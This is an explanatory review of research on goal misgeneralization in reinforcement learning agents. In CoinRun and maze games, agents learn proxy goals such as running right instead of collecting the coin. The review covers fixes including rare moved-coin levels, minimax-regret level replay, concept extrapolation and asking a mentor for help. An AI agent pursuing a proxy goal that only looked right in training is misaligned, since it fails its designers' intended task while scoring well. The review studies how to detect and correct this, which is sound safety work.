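In CoinRun, moving the coin in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced how often agents ran past it. By one reading of the results, these agents ran past the coin about a third as often as agents that had never seen a moved coin, and moving it in more levels reduced this further. In another experiment, the coin was moved much more often but only within the last fifth of the level, and the agents learned to find coins anywhere. Small displacements worked less well in a maze game, where agents kept relying on the cheese's usual location until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

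### One level in fifty

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, varying the probability that a training level had its coin at a random reachable spot instead of at the far right. Their plot covers probabilities from 0 to about 20 percent. They counted goal misgeneralization (reaching the end without the coin) on levels where the coin's position was always random. They counted capability failures (dying or getting stuck) on the training levels, where the coin was usually at the far right.

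They report that 2 percent "greatly improved" the agents' goals and that more moved coins helped further. A reader called adamShimi, commenting on the 2021 post by jbkjr and Langosco, put a number on the plot there: 2 percent divided the frequency of goal failures by three. So about a third of the failures remained, and the proxy goal had weakened without disappearing. (The starting point was well below 100 percent, because even an agent that ignores coins runs into many of them.)

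The count of runs that reach the end without the coin could fall because agents go for the coin, or because they die more often in moved-coin levels. Those extra deaths would barely change the capability count, because when 2 percent of levels have a moved coin, 49 out of 50 levels in that count are ordinary.

There is some sign of such a shift. adamShimi also noticed that capability failures became more frequent as the share of moved coins rose, and guessed that a few moved coins teach an agent that running right isn't enough before it is competent enough to do anything better. Another possible reason is that reaching a coin on a ledge takes jumps that an agent running along underneath never has to attempt. If the agent falls, its episode counts as a capability failure, even though it was pursuing the coin. It isn't clear how much of the rise this could explain, because the 2021 post describes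 testing the agents on moved-coin levels, while the 2022 paper says the capability failures come from the training levels.

Langosco and colleagues didn't test any share of levels with a moved coin between 0 and 2 percent, so their results don't establish 2 percent as the minimum. Failures might fall just as far at 0.5 percent, or hardly at all. Later experiments in other games have tested shares well below 2 percent.

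This was also the only experiment in the paper that tested agents on a kind of level they had already seen in training. Since 2 percent moved coins gave an agent some practice on such levels, the result shows how few examples an agent needs to learn from, but it is little evidence of how an agent copes with a change that its training never included.

### What 2 percent amounts to

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 levels, so 2 percent is about 2,000 levels with a moved coin. How often an agent plays them depends on how long episodes last. OpenAI put the average at about 100 timesteps for the original game, and Cobbe and colleagues end every episode after at most 1,000 timesteps. The table gives hypothetical figures for what 200 million timesteps of training would contain at different average episode lengths.

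| Average episode (timesteps) | Episodes in training | Episodes with a moved coin | Plays of each moved-coin level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4,000,000 | 80,000 | 40 |
| 100 | 2,000,000 | 40,000 | 20 |
| 500 | 400,000 | 8,000 | 4 |
| 1,000 (the maximum) | 200,000 | 4,000 | 2 |

So even in the least favourable case, the agent plays thousands of episodes with a moved coin, though these are a small share of its training.

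The number of different levels probably matters too. In the original CoinRun, the IMPALA agent trained on 2,000 levels collected the coin in 91 percent of new ones. An agent with 2,000 moved-coin levels has an advantage over that agent because it can learn about saws and chasms from the other 98,000 levels and needs the moved coins only to learn where to go. In a training set of 500 levels, 2 percent would be only ten, and the agent might memorize what to do in those. The experiment changed the share and the number of moved-coin levels together, so it can't show which made the difference.

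### What it costs to ignore the coin

Suppose an agent never dies, always runs right and takes no notice of coins. Suppose also that it runs into a moved coin by accident 55 percent of the time, which is about what the scripted agent of Armstrong and colleagues managed. In the 98 percent of levels that are ordinary, it earns the full 10 points. In the other 2 percent, it averages 5.5. Its overall average is

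0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5.5 = 9.91 points

An agent that always gets the coin earns a reward of 10, and ignoring the coin lowers that by 0.09, or just under 1 percent. In the original CoinRun study, repeated runs with the same number of levels differed by about as much, so someone watching the training score could easily miss whether the agent had learned to seek the coin.

The calculation also shows that when 2 percent of training levels have a moved coin, fewer than 1 percent of training levels distinguish between the two goals. In over half of the moved-coin levels, an agent that runs right picks up the coin anyway.

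A loss that is small when averaged over all levels can still change what the agent does, because in a single level with a moved coin, missing the coin means losing the whole reward. If the agent happens to jump onto a ledge and lands on the coin, it gets 10 points at once, and PPO makes that jump more likely in similar situations. If it runs past the coin, it eventually reaches a wall with no coin beside it and earns nothing.

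PPO has more trouble learning from a missed coin than from a collected one, because the prediction error comes later. With Langosco and colleagues' settings, the effect of a prediction error on the advantage of an earlier action shrinks by about 5 percent for every timestep in between. If the error occurs only when the agent reaches the wall without a reward, about an eighth of its effect reaches an action taken 40 timesteps before. Their agents also had no memory, so the critic could not take the missed coin into account between the miss and the wall.

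But ordinary levels don't train the agent away from seeking the coin, because seeking the coin and running right earn the same reward there. What the agent learns about coins in the 2 percent of levels with a moved coin therefore doesn't lower its reward in the other 98 percent, and many small updates in the same direction can add up. The idealized learner that Elliott and colleagues describe behaves similarly, since even a tiny loss outweighs a difference in complexity after enough episodes.

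Training would also regularly include evidence that running right can fail. Langosco and colleagues ran 256 copies of the game at once and updated the network each time every copy had advanced by 256 timesteps. Each round of updates therefore used 65,536 timesteps of play, and the whole training run had about 3,000 rounds. If episodes lasted 100 timesteps, a round would contain about 650 episodes, 13 of them with a moved coin. An agent that only ran right would miss the coin in about six of those 13, so almost every round would include at least one miss.

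Episodes with a missed coin also take up a disproportionate share of training time, because they continue until they time out. Suppose that this takes 1,000 timesteps and that all other episodes take 100. Out of 1,000 episodes, the nine with a missed coin would last 9,000 timesteps and the other 991 about 99,000, so less than 1 percent of the episodes would make up about 8 percent of the recorded play. The true share would be lower, since some agents that miss the coin die before the time limit. The agent spends most of that extra time jumping against a wall, which is poor practice for reaching coins. But it should teach the critic that a wall without a coin is worth nothing, which ordinary levels never teach it.

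### Moving the coin often, but not far

Langosco and colleagues varied how often the coin moved, but not how far it could move. A moved coin could end up at any reachable spot in the level.

Shah and colleagues instead varied how much of the level the coin could appear in. They picked a starting point, such as 80 percent of the way along the level, and in every training level placed the coin at random between there and the right-hand end. Then they tested each agent with several ranges of coin positions, including the whole level.

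Unlike agents trained with the coin always at the end, those trained with it anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level did well in tests where it could be anywhere. In videos from Shah and colleagues, these agents collect the coin wherever it is and still dodge monsters and obstacles. The researchers conclude that even mild variety in the coin's position is enough to produce the intended goal.

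This evidence is stronger than the 2 percent result for three reasons. Shah and colleagues measured reward, so an agent couldn't look better by dying before it reached the end. They also averaged over ten training runs and tested each agent for 1,000 episodes. Repeated runs matter because, in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze experiments, changing only the random seed of the training run could change which goal an agent learned. Finally, the test included coins in the first four fifths of the level, where these agents had never seen one in training, so they had to apply what they had learned to new positions.

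But "the rightmost 20 percent" makes the change sound smaller than it was. Shah and colleagues placed the coin in steps of 10 percent of the level's length. With a range that starts at 80 percent, there are three possible positions, at 80, 90 and 100 percent. If all three are equally likely, the coin is away from its usual place in about two thirds of the training levels, compared with 2 percent in the other experiment. Widening the range makes the coin move further and also more often:

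| Coin's range starts at | Possible positions | Share of levels with a moved coin |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0% |
| 90% | 2 | 50% |
| 80% | 3 | 67% |
| 50% | 6 | 83% |
| 0% | 11 | 91% |

These shares follow from how the coins were placed. They show that the experiment never tested a coin that moved rarely and only a short way. If the coin were at 90 percent of the level's length in 2 percent of levels and at the end in the rest, agents might well still ignore it.

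Practice near the end of a level probably helps an agent at the start of one because the two situations look much the same to it. The agent sees only the character's surroundings, so unless the end wall is in view, a coin on a crate looks the same whether it is a third of the way along or nearly at the end. An agent that has learned to steer towards the coin in one place will tend to do so in the other. Shah and colleagues' agents had a memory, so they could in principle have tracked how far they had come and looked for coins only near the end. But they would have had to learn this as well, and training gave no reward for it.

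### Why the maze needed a larger change

Langosco and colleagues also varied how far the reward, a piece of cheese, could move in Procgen's Maze game. During training, the cheese was at a random spot within a region in the top-right corner. The region's size ranged from 1, where the cheese was always in the corner itself, to 16. They then tested the agents on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere.

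The larger the region, the better the agents did in the test. But they kept using the cheese's usual location as a guide until the region was quite large, which Langosco and colleagues found somewhat surprising. By then, going to the corner no longer reliably led to the cheese even in training. The network that Mini and colleagues studied, for example, still used the usual location after training with the cheese spread over a 5-by-5 area.

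| Experiment | How often the reward was away from its usual place in training | How far it could move | Result when it could be anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues | 2% of levels | Any reachable spot | About a third as many goal failures |
| CoinRun, Shah and colleagues | About two thirds of levels | Last 20% of the level | Agents found coins anywhere |
| Maze, Langosco and colleagues | Most levels, once the region was larger than one square | A region in the top-right corner | Agents still used location until the region was quite large |

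If only the frequency of the change mattered, the maze agents should have done much better than CoinRun agents with 2 percent moved coins. The layout of the games offers a likely explanation. Consider an agent that combines the old habit with the intended goal:

- In CoinRun, it runs right until it sees a coin and then goes to the coin. This works when the coin is near the end. It also works when the coin is anywhere else, because the character starts at the far left and will pass most coins on its way.
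- In the maze, it heads for the top right and goes to the cheese once it gets close. This works as long as the cheese is somewhere in the top right. If the cheese is in the bottom left, the agent walks away from it and never gets close.

Both agents do well in training, so training puts little pressure on either to change. The CoinRun agent then passes the test and the maze agent fails it, although they have learned much the same kind of rule. The maze agent's view usually covers the whole maze, so it can usually locate the top-right corner, while a CoinRun agent's view usually doesn't show where it is in the level.

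The CoinRun results provide only limited evidence about the agents' goals. An agent that runs right until it sees a coin would do well in both CoinRun experiments, even though it has only learned an exception to moving right for when a coin is in view. Distinguishing it from an agent that seeks the coin throughout would require levels in which the coin lies off to the left, or in which the path to a visible coin leads away from the end. Neither experiment was designed to include such levels.

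In a comment on jbkjr and Langosco's post, adamShimi was puzzled that CoinRun agents needed so few examples to switch from the proxy goal to the intended one. One might expect them to need more examples the more the two goals differ in complexity, and "always move right" is a very simple rule, simpler than finding the way to the corner of a maze. Agents may need few examples because they only have to add an exception to the rule they already have, which is a smaller change than replacing one complete goal with another.

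Langosco and colleagues varied the share of changed levels only in CoinRun, so we don't know how their maze agents would have responded if the cheese had been placed at random in 2 percent of mazes. This might have worked better than placing it within a small region in every maze, because an agent that went to the top-right corner would have lost some reward in training whenever the cheese was far from that corner.

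Shah and colleagues corrected another proxy goal by lengthening the training episodes. In their game with monsters and shields, agents trained in episodes of 25 timesteps kept collecting useless shields. Other agents trained in episodes of 100 timesteps, which gave them time to destroy the monsters and continue without them. In tests lasting 200 timesteps, these agents behaved almost exactly like agents trained in 200-timestep episodes. Once the monsters were gone, the agents from the 100-timestep episodes picked up shields about as often as an agent acting at random, which suggests that they no longer sought them out. But they may have spent well over half of their training time without monsters, so the experiment doesn't show whether a small amount of training without them would have been enough.

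## What happens when levels that separate the two goals are rare or missing?

When levels that separate the two goals are rare, ordinary training can produce an agent that plays well but still pursues the proxy goal. In three small grid games from 2025, these levels had to make up about 1 percent of training in one game and about 10 percent in the other two to prevent this. Methods that look for levels where the agent falls short and replay them usually needed far fewer. The best of them worked with 1 such level in 100,000, but only with exact information about the best possible score in every level. If training contains no such levels, the missing information has to come from elsewhere, such as a person who chooses between two possible goals or an expert who can take over the controls. Researchers have tried both in CoinRun, with partial success.

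### What counts as a distinguishing level

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues give the idea of a distinguishing level an exact form in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They compare the best policies for the proxy goal with the best policies for the intended goal:

- A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal.
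- A level is *distinguishing* if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal misses out on more than some amount *C* of the intended reward.

Suppose a mouse in a maze has the cheese as its intended goal and the top-left corner as its proxy goal. If the cheese is in the corner, the same shortest path leads to both, so a mouse that heads for the corner loses no reward. If the cheese is somewhere else, a mouse can go to the corner and stay there without ever eating, so the level distinguishes the two goals. The exception is when walls completely cut off the cheese, because no policy can earn reward there and the level provides no training signal about either goal.

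A CoinRun level with a moved coin counts as distinguishing if at least one successful run to the right would miss the coin, even if a particular agent happens to bump into it. When that happens, training on the level does not push that agent to change.

The Greek letter α (alpha) stands for the share of training levels that are distinguishing. In ordinary CoinRun, α is 0.

### When pursuing the proxy goal is good enough

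The paper's first theorem is about the standard aim of reinforcement learning, which is to maximize the average reward over a fixed mixture of levels. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and α is 0.02. A policy that pursues the proxy goal in every level loses nothing in the 98 percent of levels that are non-distinguishing. In the other 2 percent, it can lose at most the whole reward. Its average loss in training is therefore at most

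0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.02

Real training never finds exactly the best policy, but stops within ε (epsilon) of the best average. If ε is 0.02 or more, a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere counts as near-optimal. In general, whenever α is no larger than ε, some policy is near-optimal in training, pursues the proxy goal perfectly afterwards, and loses more than β × *C* of the intended reward, where β is the share of levels after training that are distinguishing. If every later level is distinguishing and *C* is 0.5, the policy loses more than half the intended reward.

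The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. A policy that always goes for the cheese is also within the tolerance, and which of the two an agent learns depends on inductive bias, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out of the mathematics. Nobody can know the ε of a PPO training run beforehand, so a designer can't use the theorem to work out what share of distinguishing levels would be enough.

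A share of distinguishing levels (α) above ε doesn't guarantee safety. With α at 0.04 and ε at 0.02, a policy could pursue the proxy goal in half of the distinguishing levels and lose only 0.02 of the reward on average. It could pursue the proxy goal in all of them with the same average loss if each mistake lost only half the reward. CoinRun resembles this second case, because an agent that runs to the right still gets about half of the moved coins.

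### Training for the worst case

Rare failures barely affect a score averaged over levels. The alternative is to judge a policy by its regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward) in the levels where regret is largest. *Minimax expected regret* means choosing the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible.

An *adversary* is a hypothetical procedure that picks the mixture of levels on which the current policy's regret is highest. In the example above, a mouse that always goes to the corner has an average regret of only 0.02. The adversary would pick only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and the mouse's regret would be close to 1, even if there were only one such maze among a billion.

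The second theorem says that a policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible reward on any mixture of levels it meets later. The proof is short:

1. The policy can see which level it is in, so one policy could in principle play every level perfectly. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore 0.
2. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on the worst mixture of levels.
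3. Its regret on any other mixture can't be higher than on the worst one.

The share α doesn't appear in the result. The converse also holds, since a policy that does well on every mixture must have low worst-case regret.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The adversary must be able to choose every level the agent will meet later, and the agent must be able to train on those levels. The reward function must also be correct in rare levels, which its designers may never have considered. If a weaker adversary finds a mixture whose regret is within δ of the maximum, the guarantee weakens by only δ, so the policy is within ε + δ of the best reward.

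The first step of the proof also fails if the agent can't see the whole level, as in CoinRun. Two mazes might look identical at a fork, with the cheese to the left in one and to the right in the other. Regret compares the agent with a mouse that already knows where the cheese is, so no policy can have zero regret in both. If the unavoidable worst-case regret in such a game is 0.5, a policy with regret of up to 0.5 in every other level still counts as optimal, because improving there wouldn't change the worst case. The paper proves a version of the theorem for this situation, but its guarantee is weaker because it allows this extra regret.

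An adversary that selects levels for low reward, rather than high regret, tends to choose levels that nobody can solve, because those give the lowest rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in the corner maze, where walls cut off the cheese in about 18 percent of ordinary levels. For most values of α, unsolvable levels came to make up about 80 percent of those the adversary had stored, and the agents learned so little that they did badly even in ordinary mazes. Selecting for high regret avoids this problem because an unsolvable level has a regret of zero.

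### Three small games

To test the theory, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three games in which they could set α precisely. All three use a 13-by-13 grid, which the agent sees in full, and each square has a 25 percent chance of being a wall. The table's last column gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels at which ordinary training began to produce the intended behaviour.

| Game | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels | Proxy goal | Share needed |
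|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | Go to the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | Go to the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys as well as opening chests | 10% |

The third game is a new version of the game in which Langosco and colleagues' agents collected keys they couldn't use. The researchers classify its levels by the number of keys and chests. This is only approximate because in a few levels with many keys, all the keys happen to be on the way to the chests.

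The researchers trained agents with PPO and a network based on IMPALA for 200 million timesteps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests. They varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1, and for comparison also trained agents with no distinguishing levels and with only distinguishing levels. They then scored every agent on 256 distinguishing levels.

Ordinary training here means *domain randomization*, in which a program draws new levels from one fixed mixture throughout training. When distinguishing levels made up less than the shares in the table, the agents' rewards on those levels dropped. The agents still did well on non-distinguishing levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in distinguishing ones, so they had kept their skills but were using them to pursue the proxy goal.

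By then, the agents had trained on a surprising number of levels that separate the two goals. The researchers ran 256 copies of the game at once and updated the network every 128 timesteps. If each copy got one new level between updates, a run of 200 million timesteps would have included about 1.6 million levels, divided as follows:

| Share of distinguishing levels | Average number per round | Number in the whole run |
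|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 | 156,000 |
| 1% | 2.6 | 15,600 |
| 0.1% | 0.26 | 1,560 |
| 0.01% | 0.026 | 156 |
| 0.001% | 0.0026 | 16 |

With the cheese out of place in 1 percent of training mazes, the mouse in the corner maze had played more than 15,000 such mazes and still tended to go to the corner. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents, which improved greatly with 2 percent moved coins, had only about 2,000 such levels, though they could play each one repeatedly. In this maze, at least, a large number of examples evidently did not make up for their small share of the training levels. The comparison with CoinRun is loose because the games differ in layout and in what the agent sees.

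The share an agent needs also depends on details that have little to do with the task, as the dish game shows most clearly. The agent receives the grid as a stack of layers, such as one for the walls and one for the mouse. The researchers gave the cheese one layer and the dish six identical ones to make the dish easier to learn about. When they gave the dish only one layer, agents from ordinary training were fairly robust even at very small shares. More layers made them much more likely to go for the dish. Neither the levels nor the reward had changed, so a threshold measured in one game can't be applied to another, or even to the same game with a different input format.

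### Finding the rare levels and repeating them

A real adversary can't search every possible level, so the methods in these experiments approximate that search by storing high-regret levels. They belong to a family called *unsupervised environment design*, which *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) describes as generating a sequence of training levels at the limit of the agent's abilities.

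The simpler of the two methods is *robust prioritized level replay*, or robust PLR. It is a variant of Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel's level replay, and it alternates at random between two activities:

1. **Search.** It draws a batch of new levels from the training mixture and lets the agent play them without learning anything from them. It estimates the agent's regret in each one and stores the levels where it is highest, up to 4,096 levels.
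2. **Replay.** It picks levels from the store, strongly favouring those with the highest regret, and trains the agent on them. It then updates their regret estimates.

On average, there are two rounds of search for every round of replay. The agent learns only from levels in the store, which is how this method differs from the original.

Suppose a mouse has learned to go to the corner, and one maze in a thousand has its cheese elsewhere. When the cheese is in the corner, the mouse's regret (the best possible reward minus the reward it earns) is about 0. Eventually a search finds a maze with the cheese 15 steps away in another direction. The mouse goes to the corner and earns nothing, while the best possible reward is about 0.99, because the researchers discount later rewards by 0.1 percent per timestep. This maze now ranks highest by regret, so the mouse practises on it repeatedly. Once the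 mouse finds the cheese there, the maze's regret drops and other mazes take its place.

After each round of replay, the other method, *ACCEL*, also makes 12 small random changes to the levels the agent has just trained on, estimates the agent's regret in the altered levels and stores those with high regret. In the main experiments, a change could add or remove a wall, or move the mouse, a key or a chest. It could not move the cheese into or out of the corner, put it on or off the dish, or alter the number of keys and chests. ACCEL therefore couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but it could produce many variations of a distinguishing level once it had found one.

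Both methods require the best possible reward in a level, which was either estimated or calculated exactly. The practical option is to estimate it with the highest reward the agent has ever earned in that level. Calculating it exactly for a maze only requires finding the shortest path to the cheese, but in Keys and Chests the program has to compare 21,600 possible orders of collecting items. An exact calculation is rarely available outside such small games.

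### How rare the levels could be

In the corner maze, where ordinary training needed about 10 percent, every combination of method and estimate worked at 1 percent, and some worked at lower shares. ACCEL with exact calculation was the most robust, doing well in all three games at every nonzero share the researchers tried, including 0.001 percent. By the count above, a whole run at that share would have included only about 16 distinguishing mazes, so nearly all the practice must have come from repeating and varying them. Robust PLR with the practical estimate was the least robust combination overall.

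The researchers also found that distinguishing levels made up a larger share of the levels replayed in training than of the underlying mixture, except in Keys and Chests with the practical estimate. This supports the explanation that the methods work by finding those levels, although the methods also change other things, such as how hard the typical training level is.

An agent with a good average score could still fail when the cheese was in certain squares. For one agent from each setting, the researchers kept the walls and the mouse's starting square fixed and tried the cheese in 122 different places. Agents trained with the stronger methods generally got the cheese in more of these places, but some agents still failed at individual squares.

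The practical estimate clearly failed in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. The estimate can be too low when an agent has never played a level well. In an invented example, an agent in a level with ten keys and three chests always spends its time on keys and opens only one chest. The true maximum score is nearly 3, so its true regret is nearly 2, but its highest recorded score is 1, so its estimated regret is 0. In a level with ten chests, the same agent might usually open two and once, by luck, open three, which gives an estimated regret of 1. The method then ranks the second level above the first, although the agent can't learn anything about surplus keys there.

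Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that lucky high scores are less likely in distinguishing levels because chests are scarcer there. They think ACCEL was affected more than robust PLR because it is more flexible and can make new levels with misleading estimates as well as replay existing ones. Calculating regret exactly solved the problem, so the fault was in the estimate of regret, not in the idea of minimizing it.

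The replay methods had the advantage of more computing time. A run in either cheese game took about 80 minutes, compared with 40 for ordinary training, because the agent also has to play levels that it doesn't learn from. The researchers extended ordinary training from 200 million to 1.5 billion timesteps, but only in the dish game, where it had done best. With distinguishing levels at 0.1 percent, the agents gradually stopped going for the dish. This fits the first theorem, since longer training should reduce ε. At lower percentages, the improvement levelled off, and even 1.5 billion timesteps didn't match what most of the replay methods achieved in 200 million.

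### When the generator makes no distinguishing levels

Robust PLR can only replay levels the generator has produced, so it can't help when α is 0. Neither can ACCEL if its changes keep the cheese in its usual place. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried a version of ACCEL whose last change puts the cheese on a random square or, in Keys and Chests, makes either the keys or the chests scarce with equal probability. Although the original generator never made distinguishing levels, this version filled its store with them and prevented goal misgeneralization. It worked with both the practical estimate of regret and the exact one.

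This result shows less than it may seem to, because the person who wrote the editing program had made distinguishing levels possible, even though the generator produced none. Moving the cheese at random turns most edited mazes into distinguishing levels, so agents would have met plenty of them even without any ranking by regret. The result does show that a designer doesn't need to know the proxy goal and only needs to let a program vary whatever might vary later. In CoinRun, that would include the coin's position.

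ACCEL worked less well in two versions where its edits could turn a distinguishing level back into an ordinary one. In the first, the last change to each edited level made it distinguishing with probability α and ordinary otherwise. Variations on rare distinguishing levels usually became ordinary again, which undid most of ACCEL's copying, and agents did worse than with changes that left the cheese alone. The second version made this kind of change only some of the time, and its results fell between those two.

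All these methods assume that the agent can train, with the correct reward, on levels that separate the two goals. In a real application, that may not be possible before the agent is in use.

### Working out a second possible goal

Armstrong and colleagues gave their agent levels where the coin had been moved, but no rewards in those levels. Their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), belongs to the company Aligned AI.

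An agent trained on ordinary CoinRun levels has seen many situations with a reward and many without. Both "the character has reached the coin" and "the character has reached the right-hand end" separate the two groups perfectly. The general idea, which the paper traces to earlier work on image classification, is to train several models that agree on the familiar examples but disagree as much as possible on new, unlabelled ones. Moved-coin levels are useful for this because the coin and the wall appear separately in them. ACE uses them as follows:

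1. The agent explores 50 moved-coin levels, going mostly right, and saves the images from the first 50 timesteps in each. It gets no reward information.
2. The algorithm compares these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training. It works from pairs of successive images, with the agent's action marked in a bar along the top, since a single image doesn't show how the character is moving.
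3. It produces two candidate reward functions. In this experiment, one corresponded to going right and the other to getting the coin.
4. A person looks at one typical high-scoring image for each candidate and picks the right one. This gives the agent a single bit of information.
5. The agent trains for another 100,000 timesteps on moved-coin levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

A "prudent" version leaves out the person and pursues the average of the two candidates. The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 moved-coin levels.

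| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Scripted agent that moves right | 55.50% |
| Agent with ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, prudent version | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person's choice | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues call this a more than fourfold improvement, because ACE beats the scripted agent by 16.20 points and the ordinary agent beats it by 3.63. Subtracting the scripted agent's score is a fair way to discount coins collected by accident, but the ratio makes the result sound more complete than it is. ACE still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, and the overall score doesn't show how often it died on the way or ran past the coin. Individual levels do suggest that the agent's behaviour really changed. In the level where the ordinary agent keeps jumping against the end wall, the ACE agent turns back and takes the coin.

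The method needs levels in which the coin is away from the wall, though it doesn't need rewards for them. The best result also depends on a person choosing between the two goals, because images without rewards can't show which one the designers intended. Fortune (2023) describes the process a little differently, saying that the system itself tests which goal better accounts for the new data, but the paper leaves letting the agent choose for itself to future work. Armstrong, the company's chief technology officer, told the magazine that he had seen good progress with half as many examples and that the aim was to need none.

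Independent confirmation is difficult because the algorithm is proprietary. The paper describes its inputs and outputs but not how it finds the two candidates, so another laboratory couldn't rebuild it from the description. The figures also come from a team that includes the company's own researchers, and the paper gives one score per method without saying how much results vary between training runs, so they are best treated as a promising claim about one game.

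### Asking for help

An agent could also keep its faulty goal and ask an expert for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent on ordinary levels and another, the expert, on moved-coin levels. The first agent then played 1,000 moved-coin levels, and at any timestep it could ask the expert to choose its action. Because helping takes the expert's time, the researchers compared methods for deciding when to ask, with the agent asking equally often under each.

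They first had the agent ask for help when it was uncertain, meaning that its policy favoured one action less strongly than it usually did in ordinary levels. All five measures of uncertainty led to better results than playing alone, even when the agent asked very rarely. But the agent asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin, and hardly ever when it came to a coin in the middle of the level.

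This makes sense for an agent that has learned to run right, because its policy still strongly favours running right when there is a coin in its path. Uncertainty about actions shows that a policy doesn't clearly favour any next action, but a policy with the wrong goal may still clearly favour one. In CoinRun, the agent only encounters a situation that training never covered when it reaches the wall, where the level would normally have ended.

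The researchers then used an anomaly detector called Deep SVDD, which learns what ordinary observations look like and flags unusual ones. It was barely better than the uncertainty measures when applied to the raw images, possibly because a coin takes up so few pixels. It did better when applied to the agent's internal features, but its requests had no visible connection with coins either.

A far simpler method, asking for help at random moments, roughly matched the anomaly detector and clearly beat all the uncertainty measures. The researchers suspect that random requests help because they are spread over the whole level, so the expert can often steer the agent towards the coin before the agent passes it.

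To set a standard for comparison, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the moved-coin levels themselves to decide when to call the expert, which would be cheating in practice. Both controllers far outperformed every other method and also did better than the expert playing alone. The one that received the game's images called the expert in 11.4 percent of timesteps when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received only the first agent's internal features called the expert in 6.1 percent of timesteps with a coin and 13.4 percent without. It had learned to call the expert near ledges, where coins often lay in its training levels.

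Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all, which is a stronger claim than their experiment supports. The controller may have ignored coin information that was present but hard to extract, especially since asking for help near ledges already worked well. *Understanding RL Vision* found features that responded to coins in a different CoinRun network, at least in ordinary levels. A more direct test would be to train a small classifier to tell from the agent's features whether a coin is on the screen. Still, if the features contain little usable information about coins, no method that relies on them can ask for help at the right moment.

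*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to 19 tasks, 11 of them from Procgen, and compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand over control. No method was best on more than three tasks, and asking for help at random was again among the strongest. However, these results are less informative about wrong goals. In the CoinRun task, the test levels are harder than the training levels, so the agent needs help mainly because it lacks skill.

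The designers' way of choosing a method before the real test has the same limitation. They can't try out the real expert in advance, so they use the trained agent as the expert and a deliberately weakened copy, trained on fewer levels, as the learner, and see which method works best for this pair on the training levels. The weakened copy imitates an agent that isn't good enough. If both agents have learned to run to the right in levels where that always works, the designers can't detect the wrong goal this way.

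### Describing the goal in words

Another possibility is to tell the agent what it is supposed to do. Starace studied this in a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, listed in the software index Ecosyste.ms as *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces*. According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, Starace gave agents written descriptions of their tasks to shift their inductive bias towards the intended goal. The index links the project to BabyAI, a grid world in which agents follow instructions in simple English.

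Describing the goal in words doesn't automatically help. If every CoinRun level came with the words "get the coin" and had its coin at the far right, an agent could ignore the words or treat them as an instruction to run right, and it would earn the same reward. The agent would have to get the meaning of the words from somewhere else. It might learn it from other tasks, in which "coin" and "wall" appear in different instructions and lead to different places. Those tasks would then serve the same purpose as levels that separate the two goals. Alternatively, the meaning might come from a language model that already relates the word "coin" to pictures of coins. The outcome would then depend on whether training on CoinRun preserved that connection, since nothing in the ordinary levels would reward the agent for keeping it.

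## What do the results imply for training on diverse environments?

Diverse training corrected the wrong goal in CoinRun only when pursuing that goal earned less reward in some of the training levels. Agents trained on millions of extra levels of the usual kind played skilfully but still pursued the wrong goal of running to the right. Moving the coin in a few levels worked much better, but someone had to think of moving it, and this would not remove other wrong goals that earn full reward in every training level. Language models can also learn to rely on misleading cues, although no published study appears to have tested them with a reinforcement learning version of the moved-coin experiment.

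### What "diverse" can mean

Procgen's levels vary a great deal, but Langosco and colleagues conclude that "diversity of a different sort is needed". The experiments had different results for three ways of adding diversity: adding levels from the same generator, letting more features of the game vary, and adding variation that makes pursuing a proxy goal reduce reward.

| What the designer adds | Experiment | What the agents did |
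|---|---|---|
| More levels | CoinRun with about 100 million ordinary levels | Still ran right |
| A feature that varies, at little cost to the proxy goal | Maze with the cheese anywhere in a small top-right region | Still used the usual location |
| Variation that makes the proxy goal cost reward | CoinRun with the coin moved in 2 percent of levels | Ran past the coin much less often |

In the maze, heading for the top right still worked well enough in training to leave the agents little reason to stop.

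Varying the levels reduces the reward for pursuing only some proxy goals. Moving the coin reduces the reward of an agent that runs right, but not of one that goes for anything round and yellow. So whether levels are diverse enough to teach the intended goal depends on both the levels and the wrong goals an agent might learn.

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes two other kinds of diversity, which are more tasks within one world and more worlds with different rules. New rules probably break more correlations than new layouts do, but an agent can still learn a proxy goal. If all 16 Procgen games put their reward at the far right, an agent could train on all of them and learn to go right rather than to seek the reward.

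### Is a wrong goal cheap to correct?

An optimistic interpretation of the results is that a small amount of the right variation is enough. Variation in two percent of levels made a large difference in CoinRun, and agents that had only encountered coins in the last fifth of a level learned to find them anywhere.

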